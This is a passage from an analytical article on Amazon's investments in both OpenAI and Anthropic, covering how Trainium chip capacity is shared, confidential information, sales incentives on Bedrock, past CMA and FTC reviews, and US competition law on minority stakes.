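Amazon also has a financial reason to favor Anthropic, in which it owns a larger stake. But AWS also needs OpenAI, which has the larger commitment at AWS. If OpenAI's first experience with Trainium went badly, Amazon would lose its best advertisement for the chip. Amazon's contracts with both companies include obligations on how its chips perform, so it can't give one of them just whatever is left over.

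The conflict has been mild so far because OpenAI has barely begun to use Trainium. It will intensify in 2027, when OpenAI starts to use more Trainium chips and Trainium4 arrives. The early Trainium4 chips will be the most valuable and the hardest to divide between the two companies. If the contracts set precise delivery dates, Amazon has little freedom to favour either company, but neither company's delivery schedule is public.

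### Confidential information and advice to customers

AWS has to know a lot about its largest customers. If OpenAI reserved an unusually large cluster for the spring, AWS could guess when OpenAI's next big model was due. Engineers who help a developer run its models faster on Trainium may also learn how those models divide work between chips. Amazon promises not to look at prompts and replies on Bedrock, but that promise does not cover this business and technical information.

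Anthropic also raises this problem, describing Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and the resulting conflicts as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It says these companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms and may learn things that help them develop competing products. Amazon's competing products are its Nova and Ergo models.

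The most obvious risk, that someone at Amazon passes secrets between OpenAI and Anthropic, is probably the least likely. It would breach Amazon's contracts, and AWS has too much to lose if large customers stop trusting it. Amazon seems more likely to use what it knows in its own planning. An executive who has seen both companies' forecasts can't forget them when deciding how many chips to build or what to charge for Nova. Companies in this position usually set up separate teams that are barred from sharing information. It is not publicly known whether AWS has done this for OpenAI and Anthropic.

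Sales advice is a more ordinary problem. If the retailer asks AWS which model to use for its refund agent, the salesperson's answer may depend on which one earns AWS more, as well as on the models themselves. AWS's fees on the two are not public, but they probably differ.

These recommendations matter a lot to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023. According to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites, Anthropic's fees to these partners grew by $2.7 billion in the same half-year. If the fees relate to the same sales, the cloud providers keep at least a third of that revenue, though some of it presumably pays for running the models.

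A salesperson is unlikely to think about the value of Amazon's shares in Anthropic. Sales pay usually depends on how much a customer spends, and AWS wants the retailer to stay satisfied for years. But the retailer should still test both models on its own refund claims, which is cheap to do on Bedrock, and treat AWS's advice as coming from an interested party.

### Claude Managed Agents

On 2 December 2026, the day after OpenAI published its notice about its AWS products, AWS and Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock in preview. The service combines Anthropic's agent harness with AWS's security and controls (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). It is the Claude counterpart to Bedrock Managed Agents, the service for OpenAI's models that had entered limited preview about seven months earlier.

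The launch shows that OpenAI got little exclusivity from Amazon. Altman said in February that he liked aligning with one partner, but AWS evidently remained free to build the same kind of product with OpenAI's main competitor. The February announcement did not limit which other developers AWS could work with.

This is good news for customers. The retailer can now compare two managed agent services within AWS, each with a harness designed for its own models.

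AWS and Anthropic also announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres. AWS installs and operates the machines, which can include Trainium chips, while the customer provides the space and electricity. Prompts and replies stay on those machines, which suits organisations that can't send certain data to an outside cloud. Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, are among the interested organisations.

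None of the three companies has publicly objected to Amazon investing in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Jassy has presented it as an advantage for Trainium. OpenAI knew about Amazon's stake in Anthropic when it signed, and its revenue chief praised demand from the Amazon deal in the same April memo in which she attacked Anthropic. Anthropic's warnings are the most critical statements, but companies going public have to list their risks, so the warnings don't prove that Anthropic is unhappy with Amazon.

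### Earlier reviews by competition authorities

Two competition authorities had examined Amazon's relationship with Anthropic before Amazon bought OpenAI shares. Both did so when Anthropic was much smaller.

In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic under British merger law. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, the legal threshold at the time, and the two companies did not together supply a quarter or more of any relevant UK market. The CMA therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon could influence Anthropic's policies, which is the difficult part of such a case. Anthropic would very probably meet today's turnover threshold. If just 2% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from the UK, that would be more than $300 million.

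In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then chaired by Lina Khan, opened a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had obtained equity and rights to a share of revenue, and in some cases exclusivity or a right to be consulted on decisions. The developers had to spend a large part of the money invested in them on their investors' clouds.

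The staff thought such deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, and more expensive for the partners to switch cloud providers. They also worried that the investors would get sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law, and the report did not stop any of the deals. Khan, who has since left the FTC, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

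Neither authority considered what would happen if one cloud company owned part of both leading developers. Amazon did not yet do so.

### How the law treats small and non-voting stakes

US law forbids a company to buy shares in another if doing so may substantially lessen competition. The ban covers small stakes as well as takeovers, whether or not the shares carry votes. Shares bought only as an investment are exempt, provided the buyer does not use them to reduce competition.

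The duty to notify the authorities before buying is narrower and applies mainly to large purchases of voting shares, so Amazon could buy Anthropic's nonvoting shares without giving notice. According to Newsquawk, this structure has generally kept the cloud companies' AI investments out of formal merger review. Class N stock fits that pattern because its terms generally give votes to an unrelated buyer but not to Amazon.

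Amazon's OpenAI shares probably carry votes, so buying them may have required notifying US authorities. An exemption covers stakes of up to 10% bought only for investment, but Amazon would have had trouble relying on it, because its own models compete with OpenAI's and it was also signing large commercial contracts with OpenAI. The authorities keep such notifications confidential, and many lead to no public announcement, so they may have reviewed the purchase without saying so.

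The equity commitment letter required unnamed regulatory approvals. Amazon has since paid in full, so it and OpenAI presumably had any clearance the law required. US agencies can still challenge a share purchase after it closes.

No competition inquiry into Amazon's investment in OpenAI appears to have become public by early December 2026, nor does any letter from US lawmakers about it. The FTC is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer protection (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*), but that investigation does not concern Amazon's shares.

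### Whether the double stake harms competition

Critics can object to the arrangement even if Amazon controls neither developer. Amazon decides who gets chips, sells both companies' models, and knows things about each that the other would like to know, and it could use all of this without voting any shares. Smaller developers are in a worse position, because a new company that wanted a large block of Trainium chips would have to get them from Amazon, which owns part of its two strongest competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic hold 89% of the AI computing contracts in AIStockWire's tally, and the next largest buyer, Microsoft, has about $71 billion.

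Amazon might also prefer the two developers to compete less fiercely. If a price war cut each developer's value by $100 billion, Amazon would lose about $25 billion on paper. Amazon has some ability to discourage a price war because it helps decide how the models appear on Bedrock and what they cost there.

But Amazon also has a strong reason to want low prices, because it earns money from running models and cheaper models get more use. So far the developers still seem to be competing hard. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, and in November it was promoting Codex to win business customers from Anthropic. AWS initially matched OpenAI's own prices.

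Both developers can also turn to other suppliers. Anthropic has a larger minimum commitment to Google than to Amazon, and OpenAI's AWS contracts are only about a fifth of its total. If AWS treated either of them badly, it would risk losing later orders to Microsoft, Google or Oracle. The Anthropic investment also seems to have increased competition at first, because in 2023 it helped a young company challenge OpenAI, which had Microsoft's money and computing power. OpenAI's arrival on Bedrock then gave AWS customers more choice.

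The evidence for reduced competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore weak. The concern about smaller developers is more serious because they have fewer alternatives and less bargaining power. But a shortage of chips, with so many reserved by two customers, would raise that concern even if Amazon owned no shares in either company. Amazon's shares add to it mainly by giving Amazon a financial interest in the failure of challengers.

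The risks from confidential information and the division of capacity are also real, but would be fairly easy to reduce. Without making Amazon give up either stake, a regulator could ask it to separate the teams that serve the two developers and to deliver chips in an order set by contract. The regulator could then check AWS's delivery records to see whether either developer, or a smaller customer, had waited longer than its contract allowed.
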